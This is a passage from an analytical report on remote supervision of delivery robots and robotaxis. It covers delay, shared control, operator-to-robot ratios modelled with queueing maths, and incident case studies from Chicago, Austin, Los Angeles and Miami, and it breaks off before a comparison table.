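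The longest delays often came when the connection switched from one mast to another. In one stretch of poor signal, the network delay for each frame rose from 0.1 seconds to 4 seconds, and the trouble lasted more than half a minute. At 5 mph, a robot travels about 9 metres in 4 seconds. Late frames also queue, so the video can fall further and further behind what is happening on the street. The operator may not notice this on a quiet sidewalk where little is moving. The screen should show the age of the picture, and the robot should slow down or stop when it gets too old.

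### What delay does to the driver

*The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a controlled experiment in which ten volunteers, with an average age of 23, used a joystick to drive a simulated robot along a set route as quickly and accurately as they could. Each person drove with six delays between the joystick and the robot, from zero to 500 milliseconds in steps of 100. Speed and accuracy first became significantly worse between 200 and 300 milliseconds. The volunteers' brain activity changed at shorter delays, between 100 and 200 milliseconds, which suggests that they were already working harder before their driving got worse.

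Chen and colleagues suggest a maximum delay of 400 milliseconds, because the drivers' speed and brain activity changed little at longer delays. This limit is too high for a sidewalk, since the drivers had already slowed down and strayed from the route at that delay. The experiment was also small, and the delay stayed constant during each run. On a real network the delay varies, which makes it harder to get used to.

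Remote drivers on real streets have particular trouble with braking. In *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving*, Hans and Adamy (2025) studied 25 trainees who drove cars remotely in Las Vegas for a total of 14,292 km. Safety drivers in the cars took over 183 times because of the trainees' mistakes, about once every 78 km. Trainees with less than 200 km of experience made the most mistakes, including braking too late for signs and reacting too late to other road users. In a survey of 19 remote drivers, 58% found braking difficult. They couldn't feel the car slowing down, and they had trouble judging distance and speed.

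Only two of the 183 cases carried a significant chance of damage to the car. However, Hans works for Vay, the company that developed the system, and the tests took place in daylight and dry weather. The count also leaves out technical failures.

The learning curve may be a problem for delivery robots. At their average pace, the trainees took about 11 hours to drive 200 km. A remote operator who drives for ten minutes per shift would need more than 60 shifts to get that much practice. As the robots' software improves, operators will get even less practice per shift. The trainees also had someone in the car to correct them, while a delivery robot has only its onboard software to make up for an operator who brakes too late.

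### Guiding the robot instead of driving it

An operator giving remote guidance approves the next move with a "go" command, clicks on a destination or draws a path, depending on the system. Tener and Lanir argue in *Guiding, not Driving* (2025) that short commands such as "wait" or "bypass from left" take less time than steering around an obstacle.

Remote driving requires fresh video and a steady connection for the whole session. Guidance can work with a few clear pictures and a very short command, so it is cheaper and works better over a poor connection. One interviewee in the Haifa study said that companies won't add sensors or communication relays just to let an operator open a camera with little delay. If the connection fails, a vehicle with a stored path can follow it to a gradual stop. Brettin and colleagues found that braking immediately led to rear-end collisions in up to 86% of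 the situations they selected for simulation when the driver behind took 2.5 seconds to react.

There is little direct evidence on which method is safer. In *Should Teleoperation Be like Driving in a Car?* (2024), Wolf, Taupitz and Diermeyer asked seven experts to drive a miniature car around a 30-metre track marked with foam cubes. With one set of controls they steered and set the speed at the same time, and with two others they marked a path first and then controlled only the speed. Marking the path first was slower, but the experts preferred it. Nobody hit anything, so the test can't show which controls cause fewer crashes. In a study with 23 participants, *Introducing ROADS* (2025) compared ways of instructing automated vehicles at road works, but it left out network delay, the main reason to expect guidance to do better.

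Guidance can also cause mistakes. If an operator sees a gap in traffic and clicks "go", but the robot takes two seconds to start moving, a car travelling at 30 mph will have covered about 27 metres and the gap may have closed. A designer told Boker and colleagues that something similar happens between robots and drivers. The robot signals with its lights that it is about to cross, then takes a few seconds to start, and the car and the robot set off at the same moment. After receiving a "go" command, the robot should therefore move only once its own sensors confirm that the road is clear.

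Another danger is that neither the operator nor the software checks a crossing properly because each relies on the other. The operator approves the crossing expecting the software to brake if necessary, while the software has been set to accept more risk once a human has approved it.

Coco seems to be moving away from routine remote driving. Jones reports that its newest robot drives itself rather than relying on remote drivers. Rash still expects to need some remote operators so that someone can help when a robot runs into trouble.

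### Who has the last word

With shared control, the onboard software checks the operator's command against what the sensors detect, then carries it out, limits it or refuses it. If the operator pushes the joystick forward while someone is standing in front of the robot, the software can cap the speed or keep the robot still. It can do this because the joystick doesn't drive the motors directly. In remotely controlled humanoid robots, for example, a control program on the robot turns the operator's input into motor commands, as Darvish, Penco and colleagues explain in *Teleoperation of Humanoid Robots* (2023).

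Wolf and colleagues describe several remote-control designs for cars. In the 5GCroCo project, the operator marks points on the video, the vehicle checks the resulting path, and the operator approves it before the vehicle sets off. In another design, the operator's points define a corridor, and the vehicle calculates a collision-free route inside it. Both combine the operator's judgement about where to go with the vehicle's measurements of obstacles.

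The robot's software can mistake steam from a manhole for a solid object and leave the robot stopped in a crosswalk, even though the operator can see that the way is clear. Operators need to be able to overrule false alarms like this, but that also lets them overrule a correct warning that they believe is false. Their video is flat and slightly delayed, and the robot's distance sensors may have detected a thin post that barely shows up on it.

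Habit makes the problem worse. If 98 out of every 100 obstacle alerts were false, an operator who dismissed all of them without looking would be right 98 times and save time on each alert. The two real alerts may look the same as the false ones.

Either the operator or the software should be able to stop the robot, but it should move only when both allow it. If the operator could always override the software, it couldn't protect anyone from a rushed or confused operator. Some override is still needed for false alarms, because otherwise robots will get stuck, sometimes in the road. The operator would have to mark the obstacle they are dismissing, the robot would move very slowly, and the permission would expire after a metre or two. At 0.5 metres per second, a robot has about one-twentieth of the energy it has at 5 mph, so a wrong decision is much less likely to injure someone. Contact with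 the bumper should stop the robot whatever the operator commands.

A robot stuck on a railway line may have to move faster than that, which justifies a separate emergency procedure but not a weaker rule for everyday overrides.

### What managers say goes wrong

Seven of the 15 interviewees in the Haifa study named connectivity as a primary obstacle, making it one of the most common complaints. Crowded networks slow the video, and tall buildings weaken the signal. A control centre in another country may be cheaper, but the distance can add delay, and its staff may not know the local traffic rules.

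Interviewees also described pranksters who push robots over or cover their cameras with buckets, and friendly crowds that get in the way. Operators also deal with blocked sidewalks, snow, dead batteries and lids that won't open. Some authorities require a human to take the robot across every road, so some interventions happen even when nothing has gone wrong.

The interviewees also criticised the operators' tools. An executive at a remote-operation software company said that a good driver could work for 12 hours with a good interface but would be exhausted after four with a slow, awkward one. His point that delay and badly placed buttons tire people out is plausible, though he sells this kind of software and 12 hours is an alarmingly long shift for someone controlling a machine among pedestrians.

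Boker and colleagues recommend keeping the front camera, the map and the robot's status on screen at all times, with other views available on demand. The screen should also show the network quality and whether a human or the software is in control. They want operators to have good communication skills, since the job often involves talking to people through the robot's speaker. They also propose a common interface across the industry, though this would be hard to agree on because robots and local rules differ so much.

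One proposal is for the system to remember how an operator got around a roadblock and offer the same solution to the next robot. This would save work, but it could spread one person's mistake across the fleet. A detour that was safe at noon may lead through a crowd of schoolchildren at three, so each robot should check the path again.

The executive also complained that operators send for the field crew before finishing their troubleshooting script. Boker and colleagues suggest showing a warning or making the command to call the crew harder to reach. That is reasonable when a camera needs a restart, but after a collision, sending someone to the scene should be one of the easiest things to do. The study can't show how often operators call the crew unnecessarily, because it includes interviews but no measurements of their work.

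### What the event log has to record

Boker and colleagues use the term "control ownership" for the on-screen label that shows who is in control. After a crash, investigators need this information for every moment leading up to it. A label that says only "manual" or "autonomous" isn't enough, because a human may have chosen the path while the software set the speed. A useful log would answer these questions:

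| Question after a crash | What the log must hold |
|---|---|
| Who was in control? | The control mode, the remote operator's identity and the time of every change |
| What could the operator see? | The video as it appeared on the screen, including freezes and delay |
| What did the operator tell the robot to do? | Each command, with the times at which it was sent, received and carried out |
| Did the software intervene? | Every command it limited or refused, the reason, and any human override |
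| Could someone have stepped in sooner? | Each alert, the time someone answered it, and the other robots on the operator's screen |
| Who let the robot move again? | Each restart and the person or program that approved it |

The robot's own recording can't replace the video from the operator's screen, because the robot may have recorded a pedestrian clearly while the operator's picture was frozen.

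The clocks on the robot and at the control centre also have to agree, because a mismatch could shift the blame to the wrong party. Suppose a pedestrian steps out and the operator presses stop one second later. If the control centre's clock is one second behind the robot's, the operator will seem from the log to have reacted instantly, and if it is one second ahead, the operator will seem to have waited two seconds.

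Clock mismatches between computers are easy to prevent. Provost and colleagues used satellite signals to keep the clocks on two inexpensive computers within about 13 millionths of a second of each other. Their earlier setup used an ordinary network time server and was off by up to 4 milliseconds, but even that would be accurate enough to reconstruct a sidewalk crash.

The robot and the control centre should each keep a copy of the log. If the connection fails, only the robot can record what it did next, and only the control centre can record what the operator saw and tried to do.

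## How many robots one person can supervise

Every remote operator costs money, so operating companies want each one to supervise more robots. But a robot that needs help while its operator is busy with another one has to wait, possibly in the middle of a crosswalk. How long it waits depends mostly on how often the robots need help and how long each problem takes to solve.

### Neglect time and fan-out

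The computer scientists Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich worked out an early estimate of how many robots one person can handle. It uses two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot can work well enough without anyone's attention. Interaction time is how long a person then needs to get it going again. The estimate, known as fan-out, is:

robots per person = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Suppose a delivery robot runs for 60 minutes and then needs one minute of help. During those 60 minutes, the operator can help 60 other robots for a minute each, so the fan-out, the number of robots one person can supervise, is 61. If the robot runs for only 15 minutes between problems, the fan-out drops to 16.

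These numbers are too high for a real fleet. An operator with 61 robots would have no idle time, and each robot would have to get stuck just as the previous one was freed. If robots get stuck at random times, a standard queueing model gives an average wait of nearly six minutes for one minute of help. Interaction time is also easy to underestimate, because it includes the time an operator needs to work out what is happening on the street.

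### When two robots need help at once

Suppose a more cautious company gives one operator 20 robots. Each robot asks for help once an hour on average, and each problem takes a minute to solve. That is 20 minutes of work an hour, so when a robot asks for help, there is a one-in-three chance that the operator is already busy.

Let λ be the number of requests per hour and μ the number the operator could handle in an hour without a break. The load is ρ = λ/μ, and the average wait before help begins is:

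W = ρ/(μ − λ)

With λ = 20 and μ = 60, W is 1/120 of an hour, or 30 seconds. Some robots wait much longer. About 9% of requests wait more than two minutes, which is nearly two robots every hour. The wait also grows much faster than the number of requests:

| Requests per robot per hour | Operator's load | Average wait | Share waiting over a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 30 seconds | 17% |
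| 2 | 67% | 2 minutes | 48% |
| 2.5 | 83% | 5 minutes | 71% |
| 4 | 133% | keeps growing | nearly all, eventually |

At four requests per robot per hour, the robots create 80 minutes of work every hour, which is more than one person can handle. The line levels off instead of growing by 20 requests an hour, because a robot that is already waiting can't ask again. Each robot then runs for 15 minutes on average and waits about five minutes for its minute of help.

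In the model, requests arrive independently and at a steady rate, and the operator takes them in order and does nothing else. Problems take one minute on average, but some take much longer than others (an exponential distribution). If every problem took exactly a minute, the 30-second wait would fall to 15 seconds. If the operator needs an extra 30 seconds to understand each scene, the load rises to one-half and the average wait triples to 90 seconds.

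A robot's wait for help depends on how many operators share the work, as well as on the ratio of robots to operators. One operator with 20 robots and two operators sharing 40 have the same ratio, but the average wait falls from 30 seconds to 7.5 with two operators because a robot has to wait only if both are busy. A law that capped the ratio would treat the two arrangements alike. Even when robots in crosswalks move to the front of the line, an urgent request waits about 20 seconds on average if the operator finishes the current problem first.

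### What Baemin and Serve report

Baemin, a South Korean food delivery app, runs its own robots around one of its grocery stores in Seoul's Gangnam district. The service began with four robots in February 2025 and now has more than 20, which together travel over 7,000 km a month, according to Lee (2026), in *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help*. By the company's count, the robots cover 99.2% of their distance without human intervention, and remote interventions per delivery have fallen to about one-eighth of their initial level. At launch, one remote operator had to watch two or three robots continuously. Each operator handled ten or more by April 2026 and now handles more than 20, as 변 (2026) reports in *배민, 로봇 '딜리' 상용화 2년차…라이더 파트너로 키운다*.

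These big improvements don't mean that a stuck robot gets help sooner. The number of robots per operator has grown roughly eightfold, and interventions per delivery have fallen by about the same factor. If each robot makes as many deliveries an hour as before, an operator still handles about as many interventions and is about as likely to be busy when a robot gets stuck. Since the whole fleet is only slightly larger than 20, there may also be no other operator to help a second robot.

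The ratio includes robots that aren't moving. If 20 robots work 14 hours a day and together travel 7,000 km a month, each covers about 0.8 km per hour on average. That takes less than 13 minutes, even at a slow 4 km/h. So only about four of the 20 are likely to be moving at a typical moment, though more will be at dinnertime.

Ko (2026) reports in *Woowa Brothers unveils smarter, faster delivery robot* that Baemin's newest delivery robot weighs just under 100 kg and can reach 15 km/h. At that speed, it has about ten times the kinetic energy of a 35 kg robot moving at 5 mph.

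Woowa Brothers, which operates Baemin, wants a high ratio of robots to operators because it would then need fewer operators. Kim Byung-oh, who heads the company's robotics lab, said in *[인터뷰] "2~3년뒤 로봇배달 대중화⋯라이더와 공존시대 연다"* (전, 2026) that he expects the business to be profitable with 2,000 to 3,000 robots nationwide. At 20 robots per operator, that fleet would need 100 to 150 remote operators on duty at a time, compared with roughly 1,000 at the launch ratio.

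In December 2026, Serve announced that a new driving model had cut supervisor interventions by a third and raised robot speeds by more than 50% in difficult, crowded places (Rojas, 2026, *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone*). These figures are harder to interpret because Serve had not disclosed its earlier intervention rate, as BTW Media pointed out. The rate could have fallen from three interventions per robot per hour to two, or from three a day to two. At three an hour, an operator supervising 20 robots would have to intervene about once a minute, while at three a day the operator would have little to do.

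It also matters whether interventions are counted per mile or per hour. If interventions per mile fell by a third while the robots went 50% faster, interventions per hour would stay the same, and Serve would need the same number of operators.

A low intervention rate can even mean that a robot hardly goes anywhere. *CostNav* (Kim, Seong and colleagues, 2025) tested seven navigation programs on a simulated Segway delivery robot, with 100 deliveries each. Depending on the program, 9% to 36% of runs ended in collisions so bad that a person would have had to come and recover the robot. The program with the 9% rate barely moved the robot and ran out of time in the other 91% of its runs. With the program that completed the most deliveries, the robot needed recovery in 20% of runs. These were research programs in a simulation, so the rates are a poor guide to commercial fleets. But a company that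 publishes its intervention rate should also publish how many deliveries arrive on time.

### Where the other 0.8% happens

The headline of Lee's article gives 99.2% as a share of journeys, but Baemin's figure is a share of distance, which is much easier to achieve. A robot that needed a human to take it across one 8-metre road in every kilometre would score exactly 99.2%, even though it couldn't cross a road by itself and most of its deliveries would involve human help.

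For a fleet that covers 7,000 km a month, 0.8% is 56 km, which happens to be the distance the whole fleet drove on its own each month at launch. That distance would cover 7,000 crossings of 8 metres each, or more than 200 a day.

Lee does not break down where Baemin's operators intervene. Rojas, who cites Lee's article, writes that interventions tend to cluster at crosswalks, construction zones and sudden obstacles. According to the full headline of Rojas's article, remote staff steer the Seoul robots through every crosswalk. Rojas gives no evidence for either claim. The first is plausible, since Coco's remote pilots take over in similar places, but Lee reports nothing like the second.

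If interventions do cluster at crossings, they happen where a mistake is most dangerous. A robot that stops for no reason may cause a crash if it is in front of a bus, but is only a nuisance on an empty sidewalk. Most of the distance robots travel is quiet sidewalk, so an average over total distance mostly reflects conditions there. It can also leave out help that involves no driving. If a robot waits at a curb for five minutes until an operator clicks "go", the company may count the crossing as autonomous. Interventions per crossing would be more useful, along with how long and where robots waited for help.

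### Watching the screen or waiting for an alert

Baemin's operators no longer watch every robot continuously. The monitoring system now gives them a task only when a robot needs intervention. Lee reports that the company credits this change for its gains, so part of the rise from three robots per operator to 20 came from ending continuous watching.

One person could not properly watch 20 robots. An operator who looks at each video feed for one second returns to the first after 20 seconds. A robot crosses a 10-metre road in about 4.5 seconds, so the operator would completely miss nearly three in four crossings. With two or three robots, the operator would see at least part of every crossing.

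People also get worse at watching when little happens. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for two hours and report when it occasionally jumped twice as far as usual. They missed noticeably more jumps after the first half hour. A remote operator whose robots rarely have problems does a similar job, usually over a much longer shift.

*Attune* (Zhou, Hong and Porfirio, 2026) draws on earlier research into what attracts an operator's gaze. Where people look depends on what stands out, where they expect something to happen, how valuable a look seems and how much effort it takes. A robot that hasn't had a problem for weeks is therefore easy to ignore, even when it drives into a fire scene.

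Zhou and colleagues tracked people's eyes as they watched videos of two robots, with three camera views of each. The participants then explained why their gaze had moved from one view to another. Their patterns of attention differed, which suggests that a single screen layout won't suit every operator. But the experiment didn't measure whether attention faded over time, and watching two robots is very different from supervising 20.

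With alerts, operators don't have to watch the robots most of the time, but a robot can't report a danger it hasn't detected, such as the caution tape in Jersey City. Kim Byung-oh told 전 that Baemin's earlier robots had a blind spot directly behind them, which a rear camera on the new model is meant to cover. According to Streeter, Serve's robots send an alert when they can't get through or when a safety limit holds them back. A robot that has misjudged a situation but can still move freely may therefore not send one.

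Avride says its robots don't need continuous oversight, according to NJDOT BPRC, New Jersey's bicycle and pedestrian resource centre. That may be true for ordinary driving, but after the Jersey City crash a bystander had to keep the robot from leaving, and it isn't clear whether any remote operator knew it had hit someone.

With alert-based supervision, the number of interventions can fall because the robots need less help or because they send fewer alerts when they need it. A company can find out which by having someone review a random sample of crossings where the robot sent no alert. It can also test its operators by sending them staged alerts, much as airports insert fake weapons into the X-ray images that baggage screeners see.

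### The people the ratio leaves out

A ratio of 20 robots to one remote operator leaves out everyone who works on the street, including field workers like those Cheon and Shin met in Seoul. If a company counts only remote interventions, its figures omit these workers' hands-on steering. A company with 20 robots, one remote operator and four field workers could advertise 20 robots per person while employing one person for every four robots.

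Cheon and Shin don't name the companies in their study, and nothing in it connects these practices to Baemin. Close supervision is also sensible in a test bed. It becomes a problem when a company uses the results to argue that it can run robots elsewhere with far fewer people. In Seoul, the field workers photographed the robots' dashboards after deliveries to record figures such as the distance travelled, so those figures came from trips on which a worker had been there to help.

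Passers-by also help, without pay. Cheon and Shin found that people routinely gave way to the robots, and each person who steps aside may save a remote operator an alert. Rojas mentions research on online videos in which seven pedestrians pushed a stuck robot, and one then walked along with their arms around it. If a stranger frees a robot within seconds, its operator may never have to step in. The same robot would need more interventions on a street where people are less patient, or where a wheelchair user has no room to move aside.

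Economic models can also leave out remote operators. *CostNav* includes electricity, repairs, refunds, injuries and property damage in its running costs, but not the operators' wages. Even without those wages, all seven programs lost money on every delivery.

### When the whole fleet needs help

The queueing model assumes that robots need help independently of one another. Snow, a phone network failure or a faulty software update can make every robot need help at the same time. If 20 robots ask one operator for help at once, and each problem takes a minute, the last robot waits 19 minutes and the average wait is 9.5 minutes. Sharing robots among operators doesn't solve this, because a company with 100 operators and 2,000 robots would need just as long to clear the line.

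The San Francisco power cut of December 2025 left more than 1,500 Waymo robotaxis needing help. NJDOT BPRC doesn't explain why the cars stopped. A power cut can disable phone masts, but it also turns off traffic lights, so many cars may face the same unfamiliar situation at once. If each car needed one minute of an operator's time, 1,500 requests would take 25 hours of work. With 75 operators, one for every 20 cars, the last car would still wait about 19 minutes, and by then the traffic jam would probably have made its problem harder to solve.

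Bad weather is a more ordinary cause of the same problem for delivery robots. Kim Byung-oh wants Baemin's robots to make deliveries when the weather is too bad for human riders, and his team is still improving the software for those conditions. If demand for robots peaks in a storm, the most robots will be on the street when each is most likely to need help.

A company can prepare for this without paying dozens of operators to sit idle for most of the year. Its dispatch software can hold robots at restaurants when the line for help gets too long, and robots already on their way can pull over. At crossings where they often need help, robots can wait on the sidewalk until an operator is free. Some customers will get cold food or none at all, but a robot parked against a wall can wait 19 minutes without blocking a curb ramp.

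## How human instructions lead robots into harm

People can contribute to a robot accident in five ways. A remote operator can give a wrong command, give a sensible command too late, dismiss a warning, or fail to step in. Before the robot sets off, a person or a dispatch program can also route it into a foreseeable danger, such as a flooded street, a closed path or a rail crossing. One accident can involve several of these, and a company usually bases its fix on the one it names as the cause.

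### Two bus shelters in three days

On Sunday, March 22, 2026, a Serve robot in Chicago's West Town neighbourhood drove almost halfway past a bus shelter, then suddenly turned toward it and smashed through the glass. After a few moments it backed up several feet, and it later drove off, shaking broken glass onto the sidewalk. Popular Science describes the crash from videos but dates it to Monday. The Sunday date comes from the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1567*.

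Serve's Ali Kashani said all three of the robot's sensors failed at once. In the news article that GRASP Lab republished, he compares them to slices of Swiss cheese, where a hole in one slice is normally covered by another. The comparison works only if the sensors fail for different reasons. If each sensor missed a glass panel once in 100 encounters, and the misses were unrelated, all three would miss it once in a million. But clean glass under a grey sky is hard for both cameras and laser sensors to detect, so the misses probably coincide, and the true figure could be much closer to one in 100.

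Vijay Kumar, the University of Pennsylvania's dean of engineering, points out that winter dirt and snow make glass easier to detect, while rain can wash it clean. A robot could therefore pass a glass shelter safely all winter and then hit it in March.

On Tuesday, March 24, a Coco robot broke the glass of a shelter in Old Town. Carl Hansen, Coco's head of government relations, blamed a mixture of environmental conditions and "operator judgment". He said dull light had made the glass hard for the sensors to detect, and a remote operator had decided to drive through the shelter to get around one of its posts. Because the software couldn't detect the glass, it didn't block the operator's mistaken command.

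A remote operator is supposed to catch what the sensors miss, but sees the street through the robot's own cameras, so both can miss the same pane of glass. The operator does know that bus shelters have walls, even when the walls don't show up on a screen. Hansen said the crash "was not a sensor malfunction", which may be true in the sense that nothing broke, but the working sensors did not stop the robot from hitting the glass.

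Each company's fix follows from its explanation. Serve's software now slows the robots near bus shelters. Coco gave its operators more training and told them never to take a robot through a shelter, even if the way looks clear. Serve's fix works even if nobody is watching, but slowing down only softens the impact and doesn't make the glass visible. Coco's rule would prevent the crash if every operator remembered it, but it does nothing when the software is driving, and it doesn't cover the many other glass structures in cities. Coco could have put the same ban into the robots' maps so that operators wouldn't have to remember it.

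Both explanations come from the companies, as do most accounts of delivery robot accidents, and outsiders can't check them against the logs. It isn't clear whether a remote operator was watching the Serve robot. The time of Coco's crash is also uncertain, which matters because the company's explanation depends partly on the light. The article from GRASP Lab gives about 8:30 a.m., while Block Club Chicago, in an excerpt held by the AI Incident Database, gives about 4 p.m.

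The role of Coco's operator also emerged late. The company first said that it was investigating and that this was its only such collision in more than a million miles, according to Chicago Sun-Times' *Delivery robot smashes into Old Town bus shelter* (2026). It promised to pay for the repair and called the crash a "rare, isolated event", Fox Business' *Delivery robots shatter Chicago bus shelter glass in separate incidents* reports. Hansen's remarks about the operator appeared in the May article. OECD's machine-written summary, *Autonomous Delivery Robots Crash Into Bus Shelters, Causing Property Damage*, attributes the Chicago crashes to faulty AI navigation, so a count of human errors based on such entries would miss this one.

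Nobody was hurt in either crash. Josh Robertson, a Chicago parent who petitioned the city to pause its robot trial, pointed out that someone could have been standing behind the glass.

### Waved through the police tape

In September 2022 a Serve robot that had just finished a delivery drove through a crime scene outside Hollywood High School, where police were responding to a suspected shooting. A remote operator had taken over at the intersection, as Serve's policy then required at every crossing, and paused the robot at the yellow tape. Bystanders lifted the tape and apparently waved the robot on, and the operator drove it through. Kashani gave this account in TechCrunch's *This robot crossed a line it shouldn't have* (2022), and a Serve spokesperson told Gizmodo that the cause was "human error in navigating a blockage".

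Here the operator overruled a warning from the police rather than from the robot's software. The operator had understood the police tape well enough to stop, but then let strangers persuade them to continue. An officer's signal may be hard to tell from a passer-by's joke on a small video picture.

Kashani told TechCrunch that "the robot did the right thing; it stopped", but by his account the operator had already taken over and stopped it. He concluded that people make a lot of mistakes and that Serve needed to rely more on AI. That conclusion calls for caution, because Serve has blamed the West Town crash entirely on the sensors.

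### A wrong "no" in Austin

The best-documented wrong answer from remote staff involves a robotaxi. At about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, was picking up children with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped, and its software sent a remote agent in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. There was no crash. This account comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), by the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. The findings are preliminary, and the board had not yet determined a probable cause.

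Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally, four of them before the agent answered. The passing traffic may have made the bus look inactive, but the investigators don't explain why the agent said no.

Waymo has stressed that its remote staff don't drive. It told a US senator in February 2026 that they offer guidance which the car can accept or reject, according to Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a 'Robotaxi' in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026). Being able to reject guidance is of little use when the software requested it because it couldn't decide on its own. It would have helped if the car had treated the answer as one piece of evidence and kept waiting, perhaps for a minute, while its cameras still showed extended stop arms.

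A delivery robot depends on its operator in the same way when it requests confirmation that a crossing is clear, but it is smaller and slower than the traffic it may meet.

### Crashes during remote driving

Tesla lets remote staff drive its robotaxis. In July 2025, one took over a car that wouldn't go forward and drove it over a curb into a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026, another hit a construction barricade at 9 mph. In May, a third hit a hidden tree stump at 2 mph while trying to get a car out of a dead-end road in Houston. Electrek found these cases in Tesla's reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety. By November, the newsletter writer Motorhead (2026) had counted five such cases in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*.

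Crash reports cover only collisions, so Electrek's point that every remote intervention in Tesla's reports ended in one doesn't show how risky such interventions are. Tesla doesn't disclose how often its staff take over, so outsiders can't calculate a crash rate. Motorhead found no crash under remote driving in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox, another robotaxi company. Waymo's reports couldn't include one, because its staff don't drive remotely.

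In at least four of the five Tesla crashes, the car had stopped or couldn't continue before the human took over. Remote drivers take over in situations the software couldn't handle, so they would probably crash more often per mile than the software even if they drove better.

Tesla reported all five with its automated system "verified engaged". In two, it left the remote operator out of the form's driver field and mentioned them only in the written description. A delivery robot's log could easily obscure a remote driver's role in the same way.

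### Answers that arrive late

During the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, Waymo's cars could treat dead traffic lights as four-way stops, but they sometimes requested human confirmation. They passed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, and requests came in faster than staff could answer them. Some replies came late, which added to the traffic jams, according to Waymo's account in The Verge's *Waymo explains Saturday's self-driving shutdown in San Francisco*. The power cut also knocked out mobile networks, according to Axios' *Robotaxi operators learn from stumbles* (2026). That probably made the problem worse.

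A late "go" command is more dangerous than the delays that kept the stalled cars waiting, because a pedestrian signal can run out or a gap in traffic can close before the robot finishes crossing. Suppose an operator sees 12 seconds left on a pedestrian signal and sends a robot across a 15-metre road at 3 mph. The crossing takes about 11 seconds, so the robot has just enough time. If the command arrives five seconds late, the robot is still in the road for about four seconds after the signal changes.

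Companies can prevent this by giving each "go" command an expiry time, but stop commands should never expire. For example, the robot would ignore a "go" command more than a second old and request a new one.

Public accounts of delivery robot crashes rarely include the timing of commands. A late command and a careless one look the same on a bystander's video, so the company's log is the only way to tell them apart.

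### Whether anyone was watching

On December 27, 2024, a Waymo car turning right in West Hollywood hit a Serve robot at 4 mph. According to TechCrunch's *A Waymo robotaxi and a Serve delivery robot collided in Los Angeles* (2024), Serve confirmed that a remote supervisor was controlling the robot, as was still normal when its robots crossed streets.

In the crash report held by NHTSA (2025), Waymo says its car had a green light and the robot was crossing against a steady red hand. The robot stopped in the left-most lane, the car began turning into the right-most lane, and the robot set off again into the car's path. Waymo doesn't say what the signal showed when the robot entered the road. The supervisor may have wrongly sent it out on red, or started it legally but too late for it to finish crossing. The restart was probably a separate mistake, made because the supervisor didn't notice the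 turning car or because the video hadn't shown it yet.

This account comes from the other party to the collision and doesn't fully match what Waymo's spokesperson told TechCrunch. The spokesperson said the robot had paused at the curb. TechCrunch reports that neither machine was damaged, while Waymo's report lists damage to both.

The mobility-scooter collision of September 12, 2025, described earlier, is less clear. According to Disability Scoop's *A Delivery Robot Collided With A Man With Cerebral Palsy* (2025), Serve said its software for predicting where pedestrians will go and yielding to them had instead put the robot in Mark Chaney's path. Chaney was accelerating to get past when the robot stopped, and he ran into it. He said his chair had malfunctioned ever since. ABC7's *Delivery robot collides with man with cerebral palsy on mobility scooter* (2025) reports that he also said the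 robot backed into him after the collision.

Rojas writes that Serve said the robot was not under remote control when the collision happened. If that is right, no human command caused it, but someone may still have failed to step in. Chaney had time to film the robot swerving in front of him, so a person watching its cameras would have had a few seconds to stop it. It isn't known whether anyone was watching. The robot's software had probably detected no fault, so it may not have sent an alert.

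A train destroyed a Coco delivery robot in Miami on January 15, 2026. An Uber Eats courier had contacted Coco to report the robot's location, according to Guillermo Dapelo, who filmed the collision and spoke to Fox Business' *SEE IT*. Dapelo also said the robot had been stuck for about 15 minutes, Futurism's *On the Rails* reports. Coco blamed a rare hardware failure, according to NDTV's *Food Delivery Robot Stuck On Tracks Demolished By Train In Miami*.

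If the motors had failed, no remote command could have moved the robot. But in a statement reproduced in Briefly's *Delivery Robot Gets Stuck on Train Tracks, Gets Obliterated by Locomotive*, Coco also said that human safety pilots monitor its robots in real time. If so, someone should have noticed the robot on the railway line long before a courier did. The right response was to phone the railway, whose emergency number is on a blue sign at American level crossings. It isn't clear when Coco's staff first knew or whom they called.

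The train crushed the robot and any food it held, a small loss for a company. The greater danger is to people, since a passer-by could easily step onto the tracks to push the robot free.

### Sent into foreseeable danger

Coco's robots had crossed those Miami tracks several times a day for over a year, and Hansen offered this as evidence of safety. But crossing so often also makes a rare fault predictable. Four crossings a day make about 1,500 a year. If a robot breaks down on the rails once in 1,500 crossings, a breakdown is unlikely on any given trip but should happen about once a year. Whoever approved the route accepted this risk, perhaps without calculating it.

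Austin's school district warned Waymo much more explicitly. By late November 2025, it had documented Waymo's cars illegally passing school buses 19 times and had asked the company to stop driving while children were being picked up and dropped off. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), NHTSA asked Waymo whether it would comply. According to the district, Waymo refused to stop operating near schools (CBT News, *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas*). Less than two months later, the agent in Michigan gave the wrong answer during the morning pick-up.

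Waymo had relied on a software update, which it said was complete on November 17, 2025. Most of the school bus passings that led NHTSA to open a new investigation of 2,895 cars in November 2026 happened after that date, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026). Keeping the cars away during school bus hours would have been cruder, but it would have worked whether the software or the human was at fault.

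A bad dispatch can also cause trouble even when the route has no special hazard. On August 31, 2026, several Coco robots leaving their Chicago station for the day rerouted at the same time and blocked a sidewalk, though each new route may have been fine on its own. In ABC7's *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026), Coco apologised for what it called a deployment error but did not specify whether a person or a program had made it.

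Forecasts usually give hours of notice, which should make storms the easiest danger to avoid. But the people who decide whether to send robots out have a reason to be optimistic about the risk, because delivery riders are scarce and orders are worth most in bad weather.

### What each remedy would have changed

Four remedies come up repeatedly: zones that an operator can't override, a second confirmation before a risky move, a speed cap during remote driving, and training. The table gives a judgement of how each would have affected these cases.

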